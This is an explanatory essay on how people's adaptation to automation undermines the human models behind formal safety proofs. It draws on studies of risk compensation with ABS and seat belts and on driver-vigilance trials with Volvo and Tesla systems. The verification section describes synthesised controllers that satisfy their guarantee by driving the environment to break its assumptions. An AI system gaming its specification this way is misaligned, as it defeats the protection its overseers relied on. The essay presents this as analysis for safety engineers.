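# How human adaptation and AI influence can invalidate the human models behind safety proofs

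## How a safety proof depends on a model of people

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a machine or program meets a stated requirement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and researchers have been trying to extend it to self-driving cars, robots and other machines that work among people. The safety of such a machine depends partly on what the people around it do, so a safety proof needs a description of how they may act. This description is called the human model, and the analysis takes it as given. It can consist of probabilities or of a set of behaviours the model allows.

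People change their behavior, though, once they start dealing with a new machine. Drivers who feel protected may take more risks, pedestrians may learn that a robotic car always brakes for them, and some machines choose their actions partly to influence what people do next. Putting the machine into use can therefore make a human model inaccurate, even if it was accurate when engineers finished the proof.

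### What a proof establishes

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the machine, a model of its environment, and the property the machine should have. (Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals for proving that advanced AI systems are safe, has much the same structure.) The output is a yes or a no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates the property. A yes means that the machine has the property in the environment as modelled.

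A safety proof guarantees that if the environment assumptions hold, the machine satisfies its specification. The environment assumptions are conditions on the machine's surroundings, including the people in them, and the specification is a precise statement of the required property.

An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) apply this to synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from its specification. Once the environment breaks an assumption, the implication is true whatever the controller does next, and a synthesis algorithm can exploit this. Their example is a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. When the 101st plane arrives, a controller that stops serving all planes still satisfies the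 implication.

The same holds when the assumption is about a person. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2021) points out that the human supplies the robot's input, and that engineers verify the robot's behaviour only for inputs that meet a stated condition. If the person violates that condition, the guarantee no longer holds. The paper adds that writing the condition down exposes the limits of the proof and helps designers build machines that degrade gracefully beyond them. *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), goes a little further and asks engineers to state how sensitive their assurances are to changes in context.

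### A car and a pedestrian

A safety proof can stay correct while the protection it gives shrinks, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. A car travels at 10 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react, and then slows at 5 m/s². It covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m before the brakes take hold and 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so it needs 15 m to stop. This proves that if nobody steps into the car's path nearer than 15 m, the car stops before it reaches anyone.

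Suppose that people stepped out less than 15 m ahead of the car once in every 10,000 passes before deployment, and once in every 1,000 afterwards. The theorem is still true, but it now fails to apply ten times as often. For a fleet that makes a million passes a day, that is 1,000 times a day instead of 100. Some of these cases will end harmlessly because the pedestrian jumps back. But if the pedestrian stays put, the car hits them at about 5.5 m/s if they stepped out 12 m ahead, and at about 9.5 m/s if they stepped out 6 m ahead.

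The problem can be noticed only by observing how people on the street behave, because the derivation is correct and checking it again would reveal no error.

### Three kinds of human model

The 15 m rule is one way of modeling pedestrians, as a bounded set of permitted actions. The proof has to cover everything people might do inside the set, but nothing outside it. If the analyst makes the set larger, pedestrians will violate the assumption less often, but the car will have to drive more slowly.

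Alternatively, the analyst can fit a probability distribution to recorded behaviour. With the figures above, the analyst would claim that the assumption behind the stopping calculation holds in 99.99% of passes. This approach uses real data and lets the car drive at an ordinary speed, but the claim is false after the change in behaviour, when the correct figure is 99.9%. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to draw a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. The analyst does not have to choose a particular distribution, but the basic form of the method still requires future behaviour to resemble past behaviour.

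The most cautious option is to treat the person as an unrestricted adversary who may do anything physically possible, which turns the analysis into a zero-sum game between person and machine. No change of habits can falsify this model, but it severely restricts what the car may do. If a person can appear at any distance, no speed above zero is safe. Even if the analyst assumes that nobody appears closer than 1 m, the car is limited to about 1.5 m/s, which is walking pace. Kress-Gazit and colleagues similarly note that the safest way to merge onto a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road that could take a very long time.

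*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) compares all three kinds on one task, in which a wheeled robot has to cross a room where a person is walking. In the robot's probabilistic model, the person is heading for one of two goals, with some random variation in direction, and the robot updates the probability of each goal after each observation. In one illustration, the person walks straight between the two goals, which no setting of the model describes. A robot that relies on the resulting probabilities may confidently plan an unsafe path.

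At the other extreme, the robot can avoid every position the person could physically reach. This is safe, but the forbidden region is so large that it badly hampers the robot, and such predictors typically ignore what the robot has seen the person do. Bansal and colleagues' method falls between the two. At each step it keeps only the actions whose probability under the current belief is at least a threshold δ, and treats them as equally possible. Errors in the exact probabilities then matter little unless they push an action the person really takes below the threshold. In simulation and on a physical robot, the resulting plans were robust to a wrong human model and less cautious than worst-case plans.

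This does not resolve the choice, because the threshold δ is itself an assumption about people. Lowering δ enlarges the forbidden region, while raising it leaves more of what people actually do outside the set.

### Why people are harder to model than machines

Early successes in formal verification involved systems such as device drivers, where, as Seshia and colleagues explain, the boundary between the system and its environment is well defined. Engineers could use an environment model that allowed more behaviour than would ever occur. For a car in rush-hour traffic, such a permissive model produces too many spurious bug reports, and it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter.

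The human model can instead be learned from data. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from their actions. Seshia and colleagues warn that its accuracy depends on which features of the situation the designer encoded and on the amount and quality of the data. They want the model to include any remaining uncertainty about the learned parameters, so that the proof must account for it.

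In practice, engineers' models of people are patchy. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews the models available for aviation, a field with decades of research on pilots and air traffic controllers. Engineers can model the machine because they design it, and they can model the physical environment from domain knowledge. Wang and Pinto judge the human model to be considerably harder because it has to reflect psychological, neurological and social factors that are hard to formalize.

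Wang and Pinto sort the models into descriptive ones, which put behaviour into words; computational ones, which a computer can run to make predictions; and formal ones, which support proofs. A typical formal model breaks a pilot's procedure into individual actions, sometimes with errors added, and a program then searches every possible sequence for a violation. Computational models tend to contain more detail, and many handle chance well, but a simulation tests only the scenarios that somebody runs.

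The survey's table of formal models has twelve entries. Only one can handle probabilities, and none focuses on trust or complacency. This is a serious gap because trust and complacency change as people get used to automation. The human factors literature does contain accounts of that change. Wang and Pinto describe a conceptual model in which complacency varies with a person's experience of the automation, and another in which trust and reliance affect each other. These accounts had mostly not been incorporated into the models used in proofs, at least in aviation up to the time of the survey.

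### Three ways for a human model to be wrong

In the street example, people now step out once in every 1,000 passes. Perhaps they always did, and the original count was wrong because the observers chose quiet roads. The count may also have been right, and a school has since opened nearby. Or people may have learned that this car brakes for them. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) similarly distinguishes between a machine operating in a setting it wasn't designed for, a setting that changes over time, and a setting that the machine itself changes.

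The fleet's own records would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a comparison, such as similar streets where the cars do not run. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better observation before deployment corrects a bad count, and repeated measurement picks up the effect of the school. Change caused by the cars themselves is harder to address. Trials and simulator studies can give hints of it, but records from before deployment cannot show how people react to cars they have not yet met. People's behavior may also change again each time engineers revise the cars' policy, the rule by which they choose actions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that a car's control policy may alter how pedestrians behave, and so invalidate the guarantees that earlier methods provide.

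Some human models have no term for such a reaction. In Bansal and colleagues' walking example, a person's direction depends on the person's position and goal, and the robot does not appear in the formula. Their framework includes a term for drift in human behaviour over time, but the equation does not link that drift to the robot's actions.

Seshia and colleagues propose that the machine should monitor its environment assumptions while it runs. This is sensible, but the car's monitor would detect somebody stepping out 8 m ahead only when the theorem had already stopped applying. A long record of such events is more useful than any single alarm because it would show the rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Leahy and colleagues consider existing monitoring techniques insufficient because engineers still lack methods for distinguishing a machine that has left the conditions it was designed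 for from one whose model of those conditions is no longer right.

The guarantee is also an implication, so it holds whenever its assumptions are false, even if the system itself made them false. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a coach who promises the owners a win if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player. Likewise, a synthesised controller can meet its specification by forcing the environment to break the assumptions. By the same reasoning, a car does not violate its guarantee if its driving tempts people to step out at 8 m.

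One safeguard that Bloem and colleagues review is to check that the environment can keep the assumptions whatever the machine does. They regard this as a strong condition, yet pedestrians would pass it easily, since they can always stay on the kerb. The check rules out cases where the machine forces people to break an assumption, but on the street people stop keeping to it even though they still could.

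In *Considering human/machine interactions*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn that models of drivers are likely to go out of date as people get used to automation and adapt to it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues make the same point about machine operators, who cut corners and leave less room around obstacles as they grow familiar with the equipment. Both are expert judgements, and neither includes an estimate of how quickly or how much a model loses accuracy.

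The York guidance names three adaptations that researchers have studied: risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they feel better protected; the exploitation of cautious vehicles by other road users; and over-trust, in which people rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It also describes less-studied cases. A driver used to a car with many automatic features may rent a simpler one and wait for it to do something it cannot do. On a closed site where nearly all the trucks drive themselves, staff may become so used to them that they find a truck with a human driver unpredictable. Bloomfield and colleagues expect many of these adaptations to develop gradually, since automated vehicles will probably arrive gradually, and they call for methods that track the vehicles and the people together.

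## Risk compensation by people who feel protected

Researchers have studied risk compensation for longer than the other adaptations that Bloomfield and colleagues name. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns how quickly the car can stop and leaves a smaller margin. Smeed agreed in 1949 that there would nearly always be some tendency to compensate, but he saw no reason why it should always cancel the benefit exactly. Leonard Evans (1991) quotes both passages in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a survey of how road users have reacted to safety measures. Much of the later debate has been about the size of the effect.

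Traffic researchers call the wider phenomenon behavioural adaptation. The usual definition, from the OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), covers behaviour that follows a change to the road system and that the people who made the change did not intend. Risk compensation is one form of behavioural adaptation. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation for the behaviour it names, and so excludes cases where people respond to a safety measure by becoming more careful.

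### How much of the benefit disappears

The process starts with a device that makes crashes rarer or less harmful. The driver notices, and the old way of driving now feels safer than it needs to be. The driver can give up some of that extra safety for a faster trip, a smaller gap to the car in front, or a chance to think about something else. Drivers of partly automated cars, for example, look at the road less. The device then provides only part of the safety benefit that the engineers expected. In a literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) points out that this trade is not irrational.

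The offset fraction is the benefit lost divided by the benefit expected. Suppose a town has 1,000 crashes a year and engineers predict that a new device will cut them by 20%, to 800. The actual number is 880, a cut of 12%. The town has lost 8 of the 20 percentage points it expected, so the offset is 8/20, or 40%.

Evans writes the same relation with a feedback parameter f:

actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

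The offset fraction is −f, so in the example, where f is −0.4, it is 0.4. An offset of 0 means that people drive as before, and an offset of 1 (100%) means that they use up the whole benefit. If the offset is above 1, the measure backfires. If it is negative, people have become more careful.

A 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman directly measured how much of an added safety margin drivers gave up. A driver sat in a stationary car where two private roads crossed and judged the last moment at which it was still acceptable to pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the stationary car between normal and restricted acceleration, and the driver practised a few standing starts after each switch. Normal acceleration added 0.50 s to the physical safety margin, but drivers accepted gaps 0.37 s shorter, which offset 74% of the gain and left 0.13 s of extra margin.

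Evans also reports a case where the offset seems to have exceeded 100%. Herms (1972) compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans infers that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. That is plausible, but the counts don't measure how safe pedestrians felt.

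### Peltzman and Wilde

Two theories try to explain why people compensate, and they differ on how much people do so. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the economic theory to Lave and Weber in 1970 and credits the economist Sam Peltzman with developing it further.

Peltzman treats risk as the price of "driving intensity", which includes speed, thrills and carelessness. A driver who wants more of it has to accept a higher probability of death. Seat belts and padded dashboards lower that price, and people usually want more of something when its price falls. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) argues that US safety regulation prompted an offsetting response from drivers by lowering the real cost of an accident.

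The theory does not determine how large the response is. As Vrolix explains, a driver in Peltzman's model can drive more intensely and still end up safer. Peltzman's claim that the offset was nearly complete came from his data. He used US accident figures from 1947 to 1972 to project what the death rate would have been without the safety rules of the mid-1960s, then compared the projection with the actual rate. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but Peltzman found no reduction. The devices saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

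Many years later, in the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman recalled that his research assistant had looked for a benefit from the regulation and could not find any. They came to the behavioural response when they investigated further. This affects how far the result can be trusted, because an estimate of a missing benefit depends heavily on the projected death rate. If that projection is too low, a real benefit goes undetected and its apparent absence looks like compensation.

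Most later studies found a benefit. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Cars built to the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of the shift Peltzman reported. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering effects of the devices were much larger.

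The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis makes a stronger prediction. In his account, each person has a target level of risk, continually compares it with the risk they perceive, and acts to remove the difference. When a car becomes safer, its driver perceives less risk than the target and drives more dangerously until the two match. On this theory, a safety measure can help only while people are still adjusting to it, unless it changes their target. Wilde proposed changing the target by rewarding people for driving safely and avoiding crashes, and punishing them for driving unsafely and crashing.

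The two theories disagree about what drivers do with extra safety. In Peltzman's theory, drivers divide it between survival and other goods according to their preferences, so any offset is possible. In Wilde's theory, drivers take enough extra risk to cancel practically all of it. A measured offset of 40% would fit Peltzman's theory but be a serious problem for Wilde's.

### Taxis with antilock brakes

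Antilock brakes, or ABS, became the standard test case for risk compensation. They stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they generally shorten the stopping distance. In 1986, Langwieder used the crash records of cars without ABS to predict that fitting it to every car in Germany could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested ABS by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without it and collecting accident data from 1981 to 1983. Evans reports that the taxis with ABS had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no change in the total. Drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice than even the better brakes could justify. The researchers also recorded acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including inattention and overrating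 the brakes in certain conditions.

The offset in Munich was close to 100% when measured by the number of crashes, but lower when measured by harm, because the extra crashes were milder than the ones ABS prevented. Evans concludes that ABS helped less than expected. The comparison with Langwieder's forecast is also loose, because his forecast covered severe crashes across a whole country.

The Munich study is valuable because it used random assignment. In German insurance data, cars with ABS also had more crashes, but riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy ABS. But taxi drivers are unusual. They drive all day, so they quickly learn what their brakes can do, and faster trips can earn them money.

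The second taxi study, Sagberg and colleagues' *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), observed driving behaviour instead of counting crashes. The researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport without the drivers' knowledge and matched the recordings to questionnaires the drivers filled in on arrival. Taxis with ABS followed the car in front at significantly shorter time gaps. They did not drive faster, though dense traffic may have prevented that. Drivers with ABS also changed lanes less and wore seat belts less often, but other differences between the drivers and their cars could explain both findings. Because the cars were not assigned at random, the same doubt applies to some extent to the shorter time gaps, even though that result agrees with the Munich study.

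Not all studies of ABS have found risk compensation. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, provided drivers with six instrumented cars for two months at a time, one month with ABS working and one month without. It found no significant effect on speed, acceleration, steering, following gaps, lane changes or overtaking. The study used few cars, and a month of ordinary driving may include too few hard stops for drivers to learn what ABS does, but it did directly compare driving with and without ABS on public roads.

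The American crash records are mixed too. A preliminary NHTSA evaluation found that cars with ABS hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often. Risk compensation may explain the second finding, but drivers may also have been unable to use ABS properly. A British study by the research organisation TRL found that accidents had increased among older men and women driving cars with ABS, even when they knew about the system. TRL suggests that features of ABS as then built kept many drivers from getting its benefits, and mentions physical strength as one possible factor.

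### Seat belts and airbags

Seat belts provide the clearest evidence that people may hardly compensate at all. Evans reviews studies from several settings and finds that belt laws reduced deaths by about as much as expected from the number of new wearers and the protection a belt gives. On a test track, drivers did not systematically change their speed when they put a belt on or took it off. He places f between −0.1 and 0.2, which means an offset of at most 10% and possibly a small gain in caution. He suggests that any gain arises because fastening the belt reminds people that they could crash.

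A comparison of two Canadian provinces gave a similar result. When Newfoundland began to enforce its belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, it hardly changed. Researchers measured speed, following distance, behaviour at amber lights and left turns in front of traffic. These changed similarly in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers became slower on expressways.

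Studies of national death counts are less reassuring about people outside the car. Britain's seat belt law took effect on 31 January 1983, and Vrolix describes Harvey and Durbin's (1986) analysis of monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but their model also showed 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin did not attribute the increases to compensation, because other factors could have caused them.

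William Evans and John Graham (1991) found a similar pattern in data from all 50 American states. Belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. This would fit drivers who feel protected and take risks that endanger others. But one might expect such an effect to appear in observations of driving, and the Canadian researchers did not see it there. Garbacz, who had found little or no offset in Peltzman's model, later reported signs of one in belt data from New Zealand and the United States. Results from national totals seem to depend a lot on the data and the statistical model.

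In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a rebuttal of Wilde, O'Neill and Williams cite several studies that found significantly fewer driver deaths in cars with airbags. Wilde had cited a study in which drivers of such cars drove aggressively enough to cancel the benefit. The Oslo researchers had expected drivers to compensate less for airbags than for ABS, and they interpreted their results on how closely drivers followed other cars as support for this.

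### Newer driver assistance

Later research covers systems that take over part of the driving, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead. A literature review by Wege, Pereira and colleagues (2013), *Behavioural adaptation in response to driving assistance technologies*, found that the changes in behaviour range from safer to less safe. With adaptive cruise control, Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998) found higher speeds and shorter gaps, Piccinini and colleagues (2014) found lower speeds and longer gaps among experienced users, and Stanton, Young and McCaulder (1997) found no change in either.

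Differences between people may account for some of this disagreement. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* uses a year of complete national data from Israel on three safety systems and speeding tickets. Overall, the systems were associated with more speeding tickets. The researchers then used parking tickets as a sign that somebody was prone to break traffic rules, and the association remained only where there were also parking tickets. These data cannot prove that the systems caused the speeding, but if the systems did, an average over all drivers would understate the change among the drivers who matter most for safety.

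### Does risk return to a fixed level?

Risk homeostasis fits the Munich crash counts but little else in this evidence. An offset of at most 10% for seat belts is far from a full return to the old level of risk, and even the drivers in the crossing experiment kept a quarter of their added margin. William Evans and Graham rejected the theory based on their seat belt data, although they found some offset.

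Wilde bases his case partly on long-run US statistics, in which road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987 while deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. O'Neill and Williams, who worked at an institute for highway safety, answer that deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and kept falling afterwards. They also ask how the feedback could work, since drivers, unlike a thermostat measuring room temperature, receive no signal that the national death rate is too low this year.

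His best-known example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped at once and returned to their previous level over about a year. This is good evidence that people take more care when a road feels dangerous, but weak evidence for a fixed target. Driving on the right is not inherently more dangerous than driving on the left, so we would expect the old accident rate to return once drivers got used to the change, with or without a target.

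Some experimental work favours Wilde. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggest that people can restore their target risk only where their own actions can cancel a change in risk. In a simulator that allowed this, they found that certain driving behaviours more than compensated for the change. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and overcompensation in particular behaviours does not show that total risk settles at a target.

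The theory is also hard to test because, as Vrolix notes, it does not explain how to measure the target. If deaths fall permanently, a defender can always reply that the target must have fallen too. Peltzman's open-ended trade-off is a better guide to how people will react to a new machine, though it needs an added account of when people make the trade.

### When people compensate

Vrolix describes two such accounts, by Hedlund (2000) and Elvik (2004), which overlap a good deal. The first factor in both is whether people notice the measure. Most drivers do not know whether their car doors have reinforcing beams, so the beams can hardly change how they drive.

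Compensation also depends on whether people can feel a safety measure working. O'Neill and Williams observe that better brakes, headlights or handling change the task of driving, and the driver feels the difference at once. Drivers don't notice an airbag working until there is a crash. Measures that prevent crashes should therefore cause more compensation than measures that only limit injuries, and the contrast between ABS and seat belts broadly supports this.

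People also need a reason to change their behavior and the freedom to do so. A taxi driver gains from a shorter trip, while a passenger with a better headrest gains nothing by sitting differently. In Oslo, dense traffic may have kept drivers from going faster, but they could still follow the car in front more closely.

Elvik adds two conditions that make compensation more likely. The first is that people were already adapting to the hazard. For example, drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up once it is wider. The second is that the engineering effect is large, so compensation is a particular concern for designers of very effective devices.

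### What compensation does to a proof

Suppose engineers prove that an automatic braking system prevents rear-end collisions as long as the driver follows at least one second behind the car in front. They check this environment assumption against recordings of drivers who do not have the system and have adapted their behaviour to its absence. If drivers come to rely on the system and follow more closely, the assumption will fail more often than it did in the recordings.

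The offset fraction can make this change look smaller than it is. In the town with 1,000 crashes, the device would have brought the number down to 800 if people had driven as before, and the actual number was 880. The new way of driving therefore produced 880/800 = 1.1 times as many crashes as the old way would have produced with the same device. If e is the expected cut and c the offset fraction, and if the device removes the same share of crashes however people drive, this factor is

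1 + c × e / (1 − e)

For a device that should remove 90% of crashes, the same 40% offset gives a factor of 4.6. Crashes would fall from 1,000 to 460 instead of to 100. A road safety agency would rightly count that as a success, but people would be driving 4.6 times as dangerously as the human model describes.

Risk compensation is more likely to invalidate some assumptions than others. Drivers can sense their speed and following distance, adjust them and benefit from the change, so a proof that relies on either needs data from people who already use the device. The Munich study shows that engineers can collect such data with a proper comparison group. The trial would have to run long enough for drivers to learn what the device can do, and engineers would have to analyze the most risk-prone drivers separately.

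## Over-trust and loss of vigilance in people who use automation

Over-trust involves a mistake, usually the belief that a machine fails less often than it does or can handle situations that it can't. Risk compensation doesn't require a mistake. A taxi driver who follows more closely because his brakes have improved may understand those brakes correctly. In principle, telling people how often the machine fails can separate the two. A driver who over-trusted the car should then watch the road more, while a driver who already knew and accepted the risk has no reason to change.

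Over-trust and loss of vigilance are hard to tell apart in practice, because a camera records the same glance at a phone in both cases. Either one can undermine a safety argument that depends on a person stepping in when the machine fails.

### How reliance grows

Most of the vocabulary comes from two papers. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines misuse as relying on automation so much that people accept its output uncritically or fail to monitor it. Disuse is the opposite error of neglecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains both errors through trust, which it treats as an attitude that influences reliance without fully determining it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

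People also have to calibrate their trust to the situation. A driver who rightly trusts a lane-keeping system on a straight motorway may be wrong to trust it at roadworks.

People tend to rely more on a reliable machine over time because checking it almost never reveals a problem. They check less and turn their attention to other things. They become less aware of what is going on around them and get less practice at the task the machine has taken over. When the machine does fail, they have to deal with an unusual situation at short notice.

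*Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) tries to count the skills and behaviours a newly licensed driver needs. When a car handles both steering and speed, the number of routine skills falls from 128 to 114, but the number of behaviours needed for unfamiliar situations rises from 65 to 81. The researchers inferred some of the counts because there was little earlier work to use, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact numbers.

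Parasuraman and Riley review a 1993 laboratory experiment in which people flew a simple simulated aircraft while automation watched the engine gauges. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants with constant reliability caught about a third of the automation's failures, while those with alternating reliability caught about four-fifths. The difference appeared only when participants also had other tasks. People whose only job was to watch the gauges did it well, which suggests that those with other tasks moved their attention to where it seemed more useful.

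People's trust in automation can stabilise quickly. Mbelekani and Yang (2023), in *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*, review studies of adaptive cruise control in which drivers reported feeling comfortable after about two weeks, or their trust was stable by the fifth use. They add that when a system is easy to learn to use, people may learn to misuse it just as easily.

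Personal experience does little to correct over-trust in a very reliable machine. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 hours and a driver uses it for 500 hours a year. The driver has about a 95% chance of seeing no failures in a year and about a 61% chance of seeing none in ten years. A driver who has seen no failures cannot tell from experience whether the system fails once in 10,000 hours or once in a million. Drivers would need another source of information, such as published failure rates or training, to judge its reliability accurately.

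### The takeover assumption

Many safety arguments assume that a human supervisor will notice a failure and take over correctly within a set time. This takeover assumption is an environment assumption, like the 15 m rule for pedestrians.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, includes an expectation of human vigilance in its definitions of driving automation, which Heikoop and colleagues quote. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver is expected to detect hazards, respond to them and supervise the system. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to respond appropriately when it signals for help. The definitions drop this expectation only at Level 4. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that the higher levels currently require behaviour that people cannot feasibly provide.

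The effect on safety is easy to calculate:

rate of unhandled failures = failure rate × chance of a missed takeover

If a machine fails once in 10,000 hours and new users do not take over in 5% of failures, a million hours of use will produce 100 failures, of which 5 go unhandled. If that 5% rises to 30% as people get used to the machine, 30 failures go unhandled, six times as many, even though the machine is as reliable as before.

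Now suppose that engineers make the machine ten times as reliable and that people relax as a result. A million hours produce 10 failures, and people miss 3 of them. Unhandled failures fall from 5 to 3, but the engineers would have predicted 0.5. By the measure used for risk compensation, the offset is 56%. People are still safer, and an improvement of more than twentyfold would always leave them safer, because the chance of a miss cannot rise from 5% to more than 100%. But a proof that kept the 5% figure would understate the rate of unhandled failures by a factor of six.

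The chance that a driver misses a failure has to be estimated for the moments when the machine fails, and an average over all driving may be different. Drivers tend to turn to other things when the road looks clear, so they may be fairly attentive in visibly difficult traffic and least attentive when the machine fails without warning on an easy road.

### Partial automation in Volvos

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have studied how drivers change during their first month with partial automation. They lent volunteers instrumented cars and analysed the video. The earliest of these trials, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), followed ten people driving a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level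 2 system that adds continuous lane centring. The longer drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, these behaviours were about as common as in manual driving, or less so.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, extended the work to 29 drivers in three groups. Group A drove before Volvo updated the software, group B after an update to lane centring, and group C after a further update to the warnings. The table gives the percentage of highway driving time spent on distracting activities that need the eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, eating or grooming.

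| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

The results for groups A and B are consistent with growing reliance. At first these drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system, but by the second half of the month their distraction had more than tripled. However, the second-half figures for both groups come from only 1.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist by 20 people. For group B, the 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction in total. Group A is also not an independent replication, because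 the 2021 study analysed an earlier version of the same group's data.

Group C provides far more data but shows no clear increase in distraction, because its drivers were already distracted about a third of the time in the first two weeks. They did more highway driving than the other groups, and in those two weeks they used Pilot Assist for several times as long as group A did in the whole month, so they may have adapted within days. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may bring the change on sooner. The groups also differed in software, recruitment and training, so the trial cannot isolate the cause.

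These drivers may not have been over-trusting the car. Reagan and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, eating a sandwich should be safer when the car is helping to steer. Drivers who save distracting tasks for those periods may be making a reasonable trade, which would be risk compensation. We still don't know whether the help outweighs the extra distraction.

The trial also did not measure missed takeovers. *Rinse and repeat* cites work by Schwarz and colleagues (2023) that comes closer to doing so. Drivers using partial automation took up other activities and then failed to recover from an unexpected failure, even though they had been told to watch for one. The paper also cites less worrying results from McDonnell and colleagues, who retested drivers after six weeks with partial automation. The drivers' mental workload was higher with the system on than in manual driving,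 and it had fallen since their first drive with the system only on the simpler of the highways tested.

### How Tesla drivers adapted to attention reminders

Many cars monitor drivers because manufacturers know that drivers stop paying attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied what drivers do once they have learned how the monitoring works. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

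At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. When the sensor registered too little force, the screen displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the car added warning tones after about 15 seconds, sometimes sooner. Finally, it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could stop the sequence just by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

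The drivers received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which stopped at the visual message. They learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5.

The video supports this interpretation. Over the month, the share of time with no hands on the wheel in the seconds around an initial reminder rose by 33 percentage points. Glances away from the road and non-driving activities each rose by 9 points. In both the first and fourth weeks, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just under three seconds to put one back, but by the fourth week they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. In 126 cases, drivers satisfied the sensor with a knee or another body part.

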